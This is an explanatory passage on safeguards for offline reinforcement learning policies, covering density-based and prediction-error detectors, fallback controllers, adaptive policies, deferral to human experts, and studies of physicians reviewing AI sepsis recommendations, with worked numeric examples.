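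### Density and where a state leads

A density model estimates how common a state and action are in the log, so a low density directly indicates unfamiliarity. The model does not predict what comes next. A log from a clumsy walker contains many stumbles, so the posture just before an unavoidable fall may be quite common in it.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, score an action by the least familiar point that the robot will have to pass through afterwards, assuming that it then acts as well as possible:

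$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here *P* is the density of the data, and a higher *G* is worse. Suppose one action leads through states with densities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.001, and another keeps the robot at a density of 0.1 throughout. Checking density only at the current step would favor the first action. The second has a lower *G*, because the lowest density on its path is 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the first.

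Looking a few steps ahead with an ordinary density model doesn't solve the problem. Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning length, there is a dataset on which this approach fails. Their example for a planner that looks three steps ahead has two branches, both with density 1/8 at every step. The planner takes the branch that earns more reward. Just past those three steps, that branch ends in a state where every action can be made arbitrarily rare in the data. By the time the planner can detect this, there is no way back in the logged data.

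The way the data were collected affects how much of the familiar region is safe in this sense. In a simulated system that spirals outwards when left alone, small random actions produced a large, dense region of data, but the system could stay within only a tiny part of it. When a stabilising controller collected the data instead, the system could stay within most of the dense region.

Kang and colleagues trained *G* from a fixed log and used it to restrict a planner with a learned model of the environment. On a hopping robot, a simulated moon lander and a simulated diabetes patient, this planner performed better than ones restricted by density or by disagreement among models. The hopping robot fell when the threshold was very loose, hopped to its goal when it was moderate, and stood still when it was strictest. Standing still kept the robot within the data, and many people would call that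 cautious, but the robot did not do its job.

The guarantee applies only if the starting state already meets the threshold. After a shove, there may be no action that meets it, and *G* can then only be used to detect the problem. *G*'s value in that state is also an extrapolation, because *G* is a network trained on the log.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

Disagreement and density can both miss a change in the result of a familiar action. Prediction error can detect the change, as when the loaded robot stopped short of the position a dynamics model had predicted.

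*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) uses Q-values for this, without a dynamics model. The method compares a network's value estimate for an action with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the estimate was 50, the reward was 3 and the next state is worth 40, then at γ = 0.99 the sum is 3 + 0.99 × 40 = 42.6 and the error is 7.4.

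The main drawback is that the error can be measured only after the action. A robot that steps onto ice gets an accurate warning only once it is slipping. Ordinary randomness also produces errors in familiar states, so one large error is weak evidence that a state is unfamiliar. The value-based version requires the reward to be measurable during use, which is impossible in sepsis treatment if the only reward is survival. It can also miss a change that affects the robot's movement but has not yet affected the estimated value.

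### A threshold for a power network

Each of these scores needs a cut-off. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a complete safeguard for a simulated local electricity grid, where a policy controls generators, batteries and other equipment over a 24-hour day.

The score again measures disagreement among the Q-networks, but each network predicts a whole distribution of future reward, so the score can separate lack of knowledge from chance. Suppose two networks both predict a return of 10 or 30 with equal probability. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree, so the score is 0. If one network instead predicts exactly 10 and the other exactly 30, each is 10 away from their average, and the score is 10², or 100.

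To set the threshold, Zhang takes states that were not used in training and compares the policy's long-run results from each one with those of a reference policy. A state is *critical* if the policy does much worse. The threshold is then

$$\tau=\text{the }\epsilon\text{-quantile of the scores of the critical states},$$

where ε is the fraction of critical states that the operator is prepared to miss. If the score is at least τ, an optimisation program takes over. It uses a mathematical model of the grid to find the cheapest settings that respect the voltage and equipment limits at that moment.

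A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose the held-out set contains 100 critical states and 900 harmless ones.

| ε | Threshold | Critical states missed | Needless switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 450 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 10 | 270 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 20 | 90 |

If a missed state is 50 times as bad as a needless switch, the strictest setting is the best of the three, with a weighted error total of 700 against 770 and 1,090. If it is only 10 times as bad, the order reverses, with totals of 500, 370 and 290. The formula for τ doesn't use the harmless states, so an operator has to check the number of needless switches separately.

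In Zhang's tests, ε = 0.10 led to a switch in 75.8% of held-out episodes. Switching removed 94.0% of the extra safety cost relative to the reference policy in critical states and recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. At ε = 0.20, the fallback ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the extra cost. These intervention rates are high, and the paper doesn't report how often the fallback would interrupt the policy on ordinary days. One reason not to run the fallback optimiser permanently is that it considers one moment at a time, so its objective doesn't reward saving battery power for the evening peak.

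The tests also show that unfamiliar states do not always harm performance. Standard measures of density and distance were about as good as disagreement at telling unusual episodes from normal ones. But among the unusual episodes, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward the policy lost, while the other measures had slightly negative correlations. A warning based on distance alone would often have interrupted the policy when it was performing well.

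### When the calibration stops holding

The choice of ε controls the share of missed cases only among states like those in the held-out set. If a new kind of fault appears, the Q-networks might happen to extrapolate similarly for 40% of the critical states it causes, so that those states score below 4. With the threshold for ε = 0.10, the safeguard would then miss 40% of the critical states, and its output would not show this. Truly unfamiliar states most need the calibration, but it is least dependable for them because they are hard to collect in advance.

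A small held-out set makes the estimated miss rate unreliable even when conditions don't change. If the set has only 20 critical states and the threshold misses two of them, there is about a one in five chance that the true miss rate is above 20%.

To identify critical states, Zhang needs the long-run results of both the policy and the reference policy from each state. A simulator can supply these results, but an offline learner with only a log would have to estimate them by off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for rare states.

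### A legged robot that can walk without its camera

In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a fallback into the policy itself. Their four-legged robot uses a depth camera to climb platforms and jump gaps. Glare, blur or a covered lens can make the images useless, and a robot whose policy relies on them may then fall.

They first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation, giving it an exact map of the ground. On ordinary terrain they sometimes hid the map, so the teacher also learned to walk using only its sense of its own joints and motion. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using camera images. The student estimates the teacher's internal summary of the terrain and gives a variance for each number in it. For an error *e* and a variance σ², the training loss is

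$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2\right).$$

With an error of 2, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2, and a variance of 4 gives about 1.19. Training therefore rewards a high variance wherever the estimate is poor. The researchers deliberately corrupted many of the images, so this variance has been trained on bad inputs, unlike the spread of an offline policy's actions in an unlogged state.

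A small network, the gate, turns the variance and other features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score drops below 0.5, the gate closes and replaces the terrain estimate with zeros. The robot then walks as the teacher did without a map. The gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. With a single threshold at 0.5, a score wavering between 0.45 and 0.55 would switch the camera input on and off repeatedly and disturb the gait.

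The table gives success rates, in per cent, in simulations with severely corrupted images.

| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Stairs up | Stairs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROOF | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| No variance estimate or gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Teacher always had the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the benefit came from practising the fallback. A policy that had practised walking without the map did fairly well even without a detector, while one that had not practised it failed every time.

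With its cut-off fixed at 0.5, the gate missed 3.1% of images with the kinds of corruption used in training, but 24% of images with two new kinds, stripes and reflection-like ovals. Its score still ranked corrupted images almost perfectly against clean ones. The cut-off was wrong for the new kinds, and there was no way to tell this from the training images.

The real robot had five trials per condition and no failures in most conditions. The worst results were with motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. Wang and colleagues had not trained the gate on blur. They caution that the variance is a relative signal and not a calibrated probability of error.

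The fallback works only in some situations. A robot can't jump a gap without detecting its edges, so the corruption tests left out gaps and high platforms. The gate checks the camera images but not the robot's posture, so if a shove tips the robot over in good light, the images may be fine and the policy's actions still wrong.

Neither of these systems is evidence that a safeguard works for a policy trained offline. Zhang's policy learned by trial and error in a simulated grid, and only the threshold was set afterwards from held-out states. PROOF's teacher also learned by trial and error, and its student learned while acting in the simulator. Kang and colleagues' planner used a model and a score learned from a fixed log, but it had no separate controller to switch to.

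Choosing a fallback will also be harder for some machines than for others. A grid operator has an explicit model that doesn't depend on the policy's training data, although an optimiser that receives the same false sensor readings as the policy will plan for the wrong grid conditions. PROOF's fallback avoids that problem because it doesn't use the faulty sensor. For the two-legged walker leaning at 50 degrees, someone would have to build a controller that can take over within a few hundredths of a second and catch or soften the fall.

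### Adapting during the episode

The rival approach keeps the policy in control and lets it change its behaviour as evidence comes in. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing between a main road, which is common in the log, and a shorter side street, which is rare. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street takes 15 minutes if it is clear, which has probability 0.7, and 60 if it is blocked. A pessimistic policy takes the main road. A policy that always takes the side street averages 28.5 minutes. One that tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked, which makes the whole trip 40 minutes, averages 22.5.

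A static policy can't do this, because it bases its action only on the current state. In another example, a robot has to leave a room with four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. If a deterministic policy misreads the picture, it tries the same locked door until time runs out. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for an incomplete log generally has to adapt, and that in some problems the best static policy does far worse.

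Their method, APE-V, trains several Q-networks from the log and treats each one as a hypothesis about the environment. The policy receives the current state and a list of weights, one per network, which start out equal. After each step, every weight shrinks according to the network's squared prediction error *e*ₖ²:

$$b_k'\ \propto\ b_k\,e^{-e_k^2}.$$

With two networks and errors of 1 and 2, the weights move from 50% each to about 95% and 5%. The policy then chooses actions that do well according to the first network. All the training is offline and covers many possible combinations of weights, so the policy's parameters don't change during use.

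In the door task, the adaptive policy could often succeed even if only one network interpreted the picture correctly. On mazes outside the log, APE-V solved 31% after training on 200 mazes, compared with 23% for a conservative version. After training on 1,000 mazes, they solved 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Gains on the standard robot benchmarks were minor, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to logs that don't support several distinct hypotheses. If the driver's log contained no side streets, they would expect no improvement over the conservative choice.

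Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should aim for adaptation whenever a policy will keep learning from experience. They say such a policy needs memory, the freedom to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself. Strong conservatism can remove that freedom, because the policy may never try an action that training has made almost impossible. In an unfamiliar state, an adaptive policy could respond to the first sign of trouble instead of repeating an extrapolated action.

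### What adaptation risks while it learns

The side street is faster on average, but it can take the driver 40 minutes, while the main road always takes 30. This risk is acceptable because the driver can turn back. A falling robot can't undo a badly chosen torque, and when a patient is given an uncertain dose, it may be too late to help by the time the dose proves wrong.

The method also depends on at least one of its hypotheses being roughly right. APE-V's weights always add up to 1, so they only measure how accurate each network is relative to the others. If the errors are 10 and 11, the first network gets practically all the weight, although both predictions are poor. The smallest error would be a useful alarm. A system could adapt while that error is small and switch to a fallback controller when it is large.

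Ni and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Exploratory actions may fail, and relaxing conservatism can bring back the overestimated values it was designed to prevent. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and say an adaptive policy can be trained to avoid risk. They also note that few benchmarks measure whether offline policies improve through later interaction.

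Ni and colleagues propose to score policies on their total reward over several episodes in the same environment. This measures learning, but it also lets later successes offset an early disaster, even though a patient or a machine that can't be repaired may not get a second episode. Over ten episodes, a steady policy that earns 80 each time totals 800, while one that crashes in the first episode, earning nothing, and then earns 95 in each of the others totals 855. They also recommend reporting the return for each episode, which would reveal the crash.

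## Handing the decision to a person

The fallback can also be a person. A designer can add a *defer action*, written ⊥, to the actions the policy chooses from. When the policy picks ⊥, a human or other expert makes the current decision.

Suppose an agent estimates the values of its three ordinary actions as 6, 5 and 3. It estimates that the expert's decision would be worth 5, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5, so ⊥, the action of asking, is worth 4.5. In an unfamiliar state, a pessimistic method subtracts 2 from the value of each ordinary action.

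| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | ⊥ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | Action 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | ⊥ |

Any penalty above 1.5 makes the agent defer, because the penalty doesn't lower the value of deferring (⊥). If ⊥ were not available, action 1 would still rank first and the penalty would not change the agent's choice.

The penalty of 2 has to come from a separate way of detecting unfamiliar states, such as a detection score, since the defer action ⊥ doesn't detect them itself. MOReL's HALT state can't replace ⊥ because nobody takes over in that state.

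Most research on learning to defer concerns single predictions, such as whether a program or a doctor should classify a scan. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, a 2026 paper on the theory of such systems, states the loss as

$$\begin{cases}\ell(\delta(x),y) & \text{if } \delta(x)\neq\bot,\\ \ell(h,y) & \text{if } \delta(x)=\bot,\end{cases}$$

where δ(*x*) is the system's output for case *x*, *h* is the human's answer and *y* is the correct one. In a longer task, as *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out, control can change hands repeatedly, and the value of involving a person depends on the state the task has reached. A doctor who takes over too late may inherit a patient whom no treatment can save.

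### Deferring now or one step later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, designed an offline method for this problem, called sequential learning-to-defer (SLTD). It starts with a fixed treatment policy, perhaps trained at other hospitals, and a log from the hospital that will use it. The expert is the log's behaviour policy, meaning the local clinicians. The method then works as follows:

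1. It adds ⊥ to the action set. Choosing ⊥ gives the clinicians control for one time step, after which the system decides again.
2. From the log, it calculates which models of the patients' responses are plausible, and samples several of them. Each time step has its own model, because responses can change over time.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates two values for each state in each sampled model. One is for following the fixed policy now, and the other is for deferring now. Both allow for later deferrals.
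4. It defers if deferring now is better by more than the cost *c* in a large enough share of the models.

In symbols, the system defers in state *s* if

$$\Pr\big(V_{\text{act now}}(s)<V_{\text{defer now}}(s)-c\big)>\tau.$$

An agent that acts now can still defer at the next step, so the rule compares deferring now with waiting one more step. Suppose that deferring now raises the value by 2 in six of ten sampled models, raises it by 0.3 in one and lowers it in three. If the penalty for deferring is 0.5, the gain exceeds it in six models, so the system defers if the threshold τ is 0.5. The gain exceeds a penalty of 0.1 in seven models and a penalty of 3 in none. Joshi and colleagues suggest a lower penalty in critical care than in chronic care, so that the system defers more readily there.

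They tested the method on a small artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 HIV patients. The table gives the total value achieved, without subtracting the penalty for deferring.

| | Artificial problem | Diabetes | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| SLTD | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
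| Share of decisions SLTD deferred | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |
| ⊥ with ordinary planning | 3.0 | 13.3 | – | – |

SLTD clearly beat both the fixed policy and the expert in three of the four tests. In the first HIV case, its advantage over the expert was within the margin of error, but it used the expert for only about a third of the decisions.

The artificial problem shows why the timing of deferral matters. It has eight states, one of which loses 5 points while the others earn 1. The fixed policy makes bad choices in three states that can lead to the penalty state. SLTD deferred in those three states, before the penalty occurred. A version based only on immediate reward deferred only in the penalty state.

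The last row of the table suggests that adding ⊥ to an existing method may not be enough. This baseline ran a standard planning algorithm on the enlarged action set. It had no information about what the expert would do, and any handover was permanent. It deferred too late in the artificial problem and never deferred in the diabetes simulator, even though the simulated patient's responses drifted during the day until the fixed policy no longer suited the patient.

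No person took over in any of these tests. The diabetes expert was another learned policy, and the HIV experts were standard drug therapies. The HIV values are also estimates from historical records.

It is less clear how well SLTD handles unfamiliar states. Joshi and colleagues split the uncertainty about the outcome into a part due to limited data and a part due to randomness. In one example each from the artificial problem and the diabetes simulator, limited data accounted for only about 1% of the uncertainty. The HIV records are more informative. When the researchers sampled just one model, which ignores the uncertainty due to limited data, the value fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in one case and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the other. Taking limited data into account therefore seems to help on real records.

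However, the rule might not defer in a state that is missing from the log. If the method has no information about any treatment there and starts with the same assumptions about all of them, the fixed policy's choice and the expert's are equally likely to be better. The probability that deferring is better by more than *c* is then below 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the policy act. An operator who wants the system to defer when it lacks information needs either a lower threshold, which causes more deferrals everywhere, or a separate test for unfamiliar states.

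### Abstaining and offering a choice

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a policy decides once per patient whether to treat. If the policy abstains, it earns the average outcome of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus *p*. For example, if the expected outcomes are 0.7 with treatment and 0.6 without, and *p* is 0.1, abstaining earns 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.75, which is more than either choice. In general, abstaining is better than either choice when the two expected outcomes differ by less than 2*p*.

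The outcomes are unknown, so the algorithm relies on disagreement between policies. It uses half the data to find the best policy and others that do almost as well. Each of the others then abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one, and the algorithm uses the remaining data to choose among the resulting policies. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with the bonus for abstaining, the chosen policy's shortfall against the best non-abstaining policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients. Without the bonus, the guarantee is only of order 1/√*n*. For 10,000 patients, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

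The theorem assumes that patients of every kind had at least some minimum chance of receiving each option, which rules out unfamiliar actions. The guarantee covers new patients only if they come from the same population. The policy abstains because the data don't clearly favour one option, which can happen even for very common kinds of patient. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, the near-optimal policies might all extrapolate to the same answer, and then the policy wouldn't abstain. The bonus is also a fixed number that doesn't reflect how well an expert would treat that patient.

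Another approach leaves the final choice to a person every time. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, train a policy that offers a set of nearly equivalent treatments:

$$\pi(s)=\{a:\ Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}.$$

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the best achievable value and ζ is the fraction of it that the designer is willing to give up. If three actions have values of 6, 5 and 3 and the best value is 6, then ζ = 0.2 gives a threshold of 4.8, so the clinician can choose between the first two actions. With ζ = 0.05, the threshold is 5.7 and only the first action remains.

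The Q-values in this formula are calculated as if the clinician will pick the worst treatment on offer at every later step. If they were based on perfect later choices, small losses could add up unnoticed. A clinician who gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of ten steps would end up with about 60% of the original value.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 sepsis patients, using 750 clusters of patients as in the AI Clinician. At ζ = 0.05, half the clusters had more than one recommended treatment. Sicker patients had fewer options on average, and the researchers suggest that the choice of treatment matters more for these patients. The formula may also contribute, since an acceptable treatment can be 4 points worse than the best for a patient with a value of 80, but only 1 point worse for a patient with a value of 20.

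In some clusters, very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suspect that these patients were so ill that heavy treatment and no treatment led to similar outcomes. Small samples could also explain it, since the method, like the AI Clinician, uses a cut-off of five occurrences.

Giving doctors a choice between treatments lets them use information that the data lack, such as side effects or a patient's wishes. But the set of treatments is never empty, so this policy can't abstain, and the size of the set depends on the estimated values rather than on their reliability. In an unfamiliar state, the set may contain only one treatment, which ranks first only because of extrapolation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) also uses an AI agent's action values to build the set of actions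 that a person chooses from. Such a system could leave out the right action if those values are wrong.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar environments

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent asks for help at the right time. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. An expert agent, trained on the new levels, supplied an action whenever the first agent asked.

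The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take, testing five measures of uncertainty, including entropy. All five improved its results, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

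They then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region containing the training data and flags anything outside it. This worked better, especially when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. But asking for help at random times worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had made its mistake.

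To find out what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% when it wasn't) and had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough, so a system that relies on that representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

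*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent can hand control to an expert and take it back at any step. Each step under expert control carries a penalty, which the researchers varied from zero to about the average reward per step.

The agent can't practise with the expert before the test, so the researchers simulated the handover in the training environment, using a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent and the fully trained agent as the expert. For the real test, they used the handover threshold that had worked best in the simulation.

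None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strong performers. Simple confidence measures beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions brought little improvement in most environments, but in ten of them a system that learned directly in the test environment when to ask did substantially better. Tuning thresholds more carefully is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule.

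Neither study used offline reinforcement learning. The agents in the mazes and video games, including CoinRun, learned by trial and error. The robot-arm agents learned from 100 recorded demonstrations, but by imitation, without value estimates or pessimism. The results may still carry over to offline reinforcement learning. If the coin is at the far right in every logged run, offline training gives an agent no more incentive to represent the coin than the CoinRun agent's training did.

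A more encouraging theoretical result comes from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an agent can learn to perform well where some mistakes are irreversible, while asking for help in a shrinking fraction of steps. If requests grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million. This agent keeps learning from the answers and applies them to similar states, whereas a frozen offline policy would ask the same question every time it returned to the same state.

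### When the expert is also uncertain, slow or tired

The opening example assumes that the expert's value of 5 still holds in the unfamiliar state, but the log may contain no evidence for this. If it contains none, a consistently pessimistic method would also subtract 2 from the expert's value, making ⊥ worth 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. The agent would then act, because its best action is worth 4.

Someone therefore has to judge, from information outside the log, whether the expert copes better with unfamiliar states than the policy does. A clinician plausibly does, having training and experience that the log doesn't record. This is less plausible when the expert is the mediocre controller that produced the walker's log. The ask-for-help experiments mostly didn't test this, because they used experts suited to the test tasks. In the digit experiment, asking for help had a fixed value, which no real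 expert can guarantee.

Handing over also takes time. If a person needs two seconds to understand the situation and take the controls, the walker has to choose 250 more actions by itself and has probably fallen by then. The value of ⊥ should include what happens during this delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the delay ends in a failure with a value of 0. Then the expert's value drops from 5 to 3.5, ⊥ is worth 3, and the agent should act even in the unfamiliar state. SLTD's early deferrals help when trouble develops gradually, but not when the walker is shoved unexpectedly. A defer action is much better suited to sepsis treatment, where decisions are four hours apart.

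Frequent requests can also make the expert less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) write in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that earlier methods assume human performance stays constant. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical workload was 50. Their method counts the cases it has already passed to the person. In one of their simulated experts, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up and then declines towards 70%. On image classification tasks, the method was more accurate than earlier ones when the human handled the same share of cases. The fatigue curves draw on psychological research, but the experiments did not measure fatigue in real people.

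Such a system may stop asking for help just when it needs it. If fatigue lowers the expert's value from 5 to 4.4 in the opening example, asking (⊥) is worth 3.9, so the agent takes its own action, worth 4, in the unfamiliar state. Needless requests early in a shift can therefore use up attention that an unusual patient needs later.

Experts can be busy as well as tired. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies reviewers who have limited capacity and give feedback late, with a cost of deferring that depends on the current state. A fixed cost of 0.5 doesn't capture this. Unfamiliar states may also arrive together. If a new disease makes 30 patients unfamiliar to the policy on the same day, the same few specialists will receive all 30 requests.

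### Can a watching doctor replace the defer action?

A hospital could do without ⊥ and rely on doctors to reject bad recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six sepsis cases and prescribed fluids and vasopressors before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all six recommendations, and two were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

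The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and would have let about 13 through. The 92% rejection rate in the paper's abstract includes cases in which the physician only asked for a senior opinion. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

If unsafe advice were rare, most of the recommendations physicians stopped at these rates would be safe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe and physicians behave as they did in the study. They would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and miss 17, and they would also stop about 2,870 safe ones. Their behaviour would probably change in practice, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations might check the next one less carefully than participants did in the study, where a third of the advice was unsafe.

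Other conditions made the task easier than real work. The physicians had no time pressure, formed their own opinion before seeing the advice, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. An extreme dose is also easier to spot than an ordinary dose that is wrong for an unusual patient.

A recommendation can influence a physician even if they reject it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved from their first dose towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a physician first chose 100 and the AI recommended 500, a final dose of 200 would score 0.25. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. In one unsafe case, the nurse tried to persuade each physician to accept the recommendation, and two junior physicians who had wanted to stop it changed their minds.

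Explanations may not help much. Physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at its explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier computer-based experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, in which AI suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres per hour and adding an explanation made no substantial difference. It also cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The 83% in the simulated ward may therefore not carry over to other settings.

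Doctors may also follow only part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an interface built on the AI Clinician. Some ignored its recommendations, some relied on them and others considered each one as a whole, but many "negotiated" by following one part and changing or delaying another. A doctor might accept the recommended fluids but not the vasopressors. This can correct a mistake, but it can also produce a combination of treatments that the policy never evaluated and that few patients in the log received.

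A doctor watching the policy is therefore a useful safeguard when there is time to think and the error is obvious. But the doctor still has to notice the problem, whereas a working defer action would withhold the recommended dose so that it couldn't influence the decision. The two could also complement each other, since a policy that deferred only for unusual patients would show doctors which patients to concentrate on. None of these experiments with doctors included a policy that could defer.
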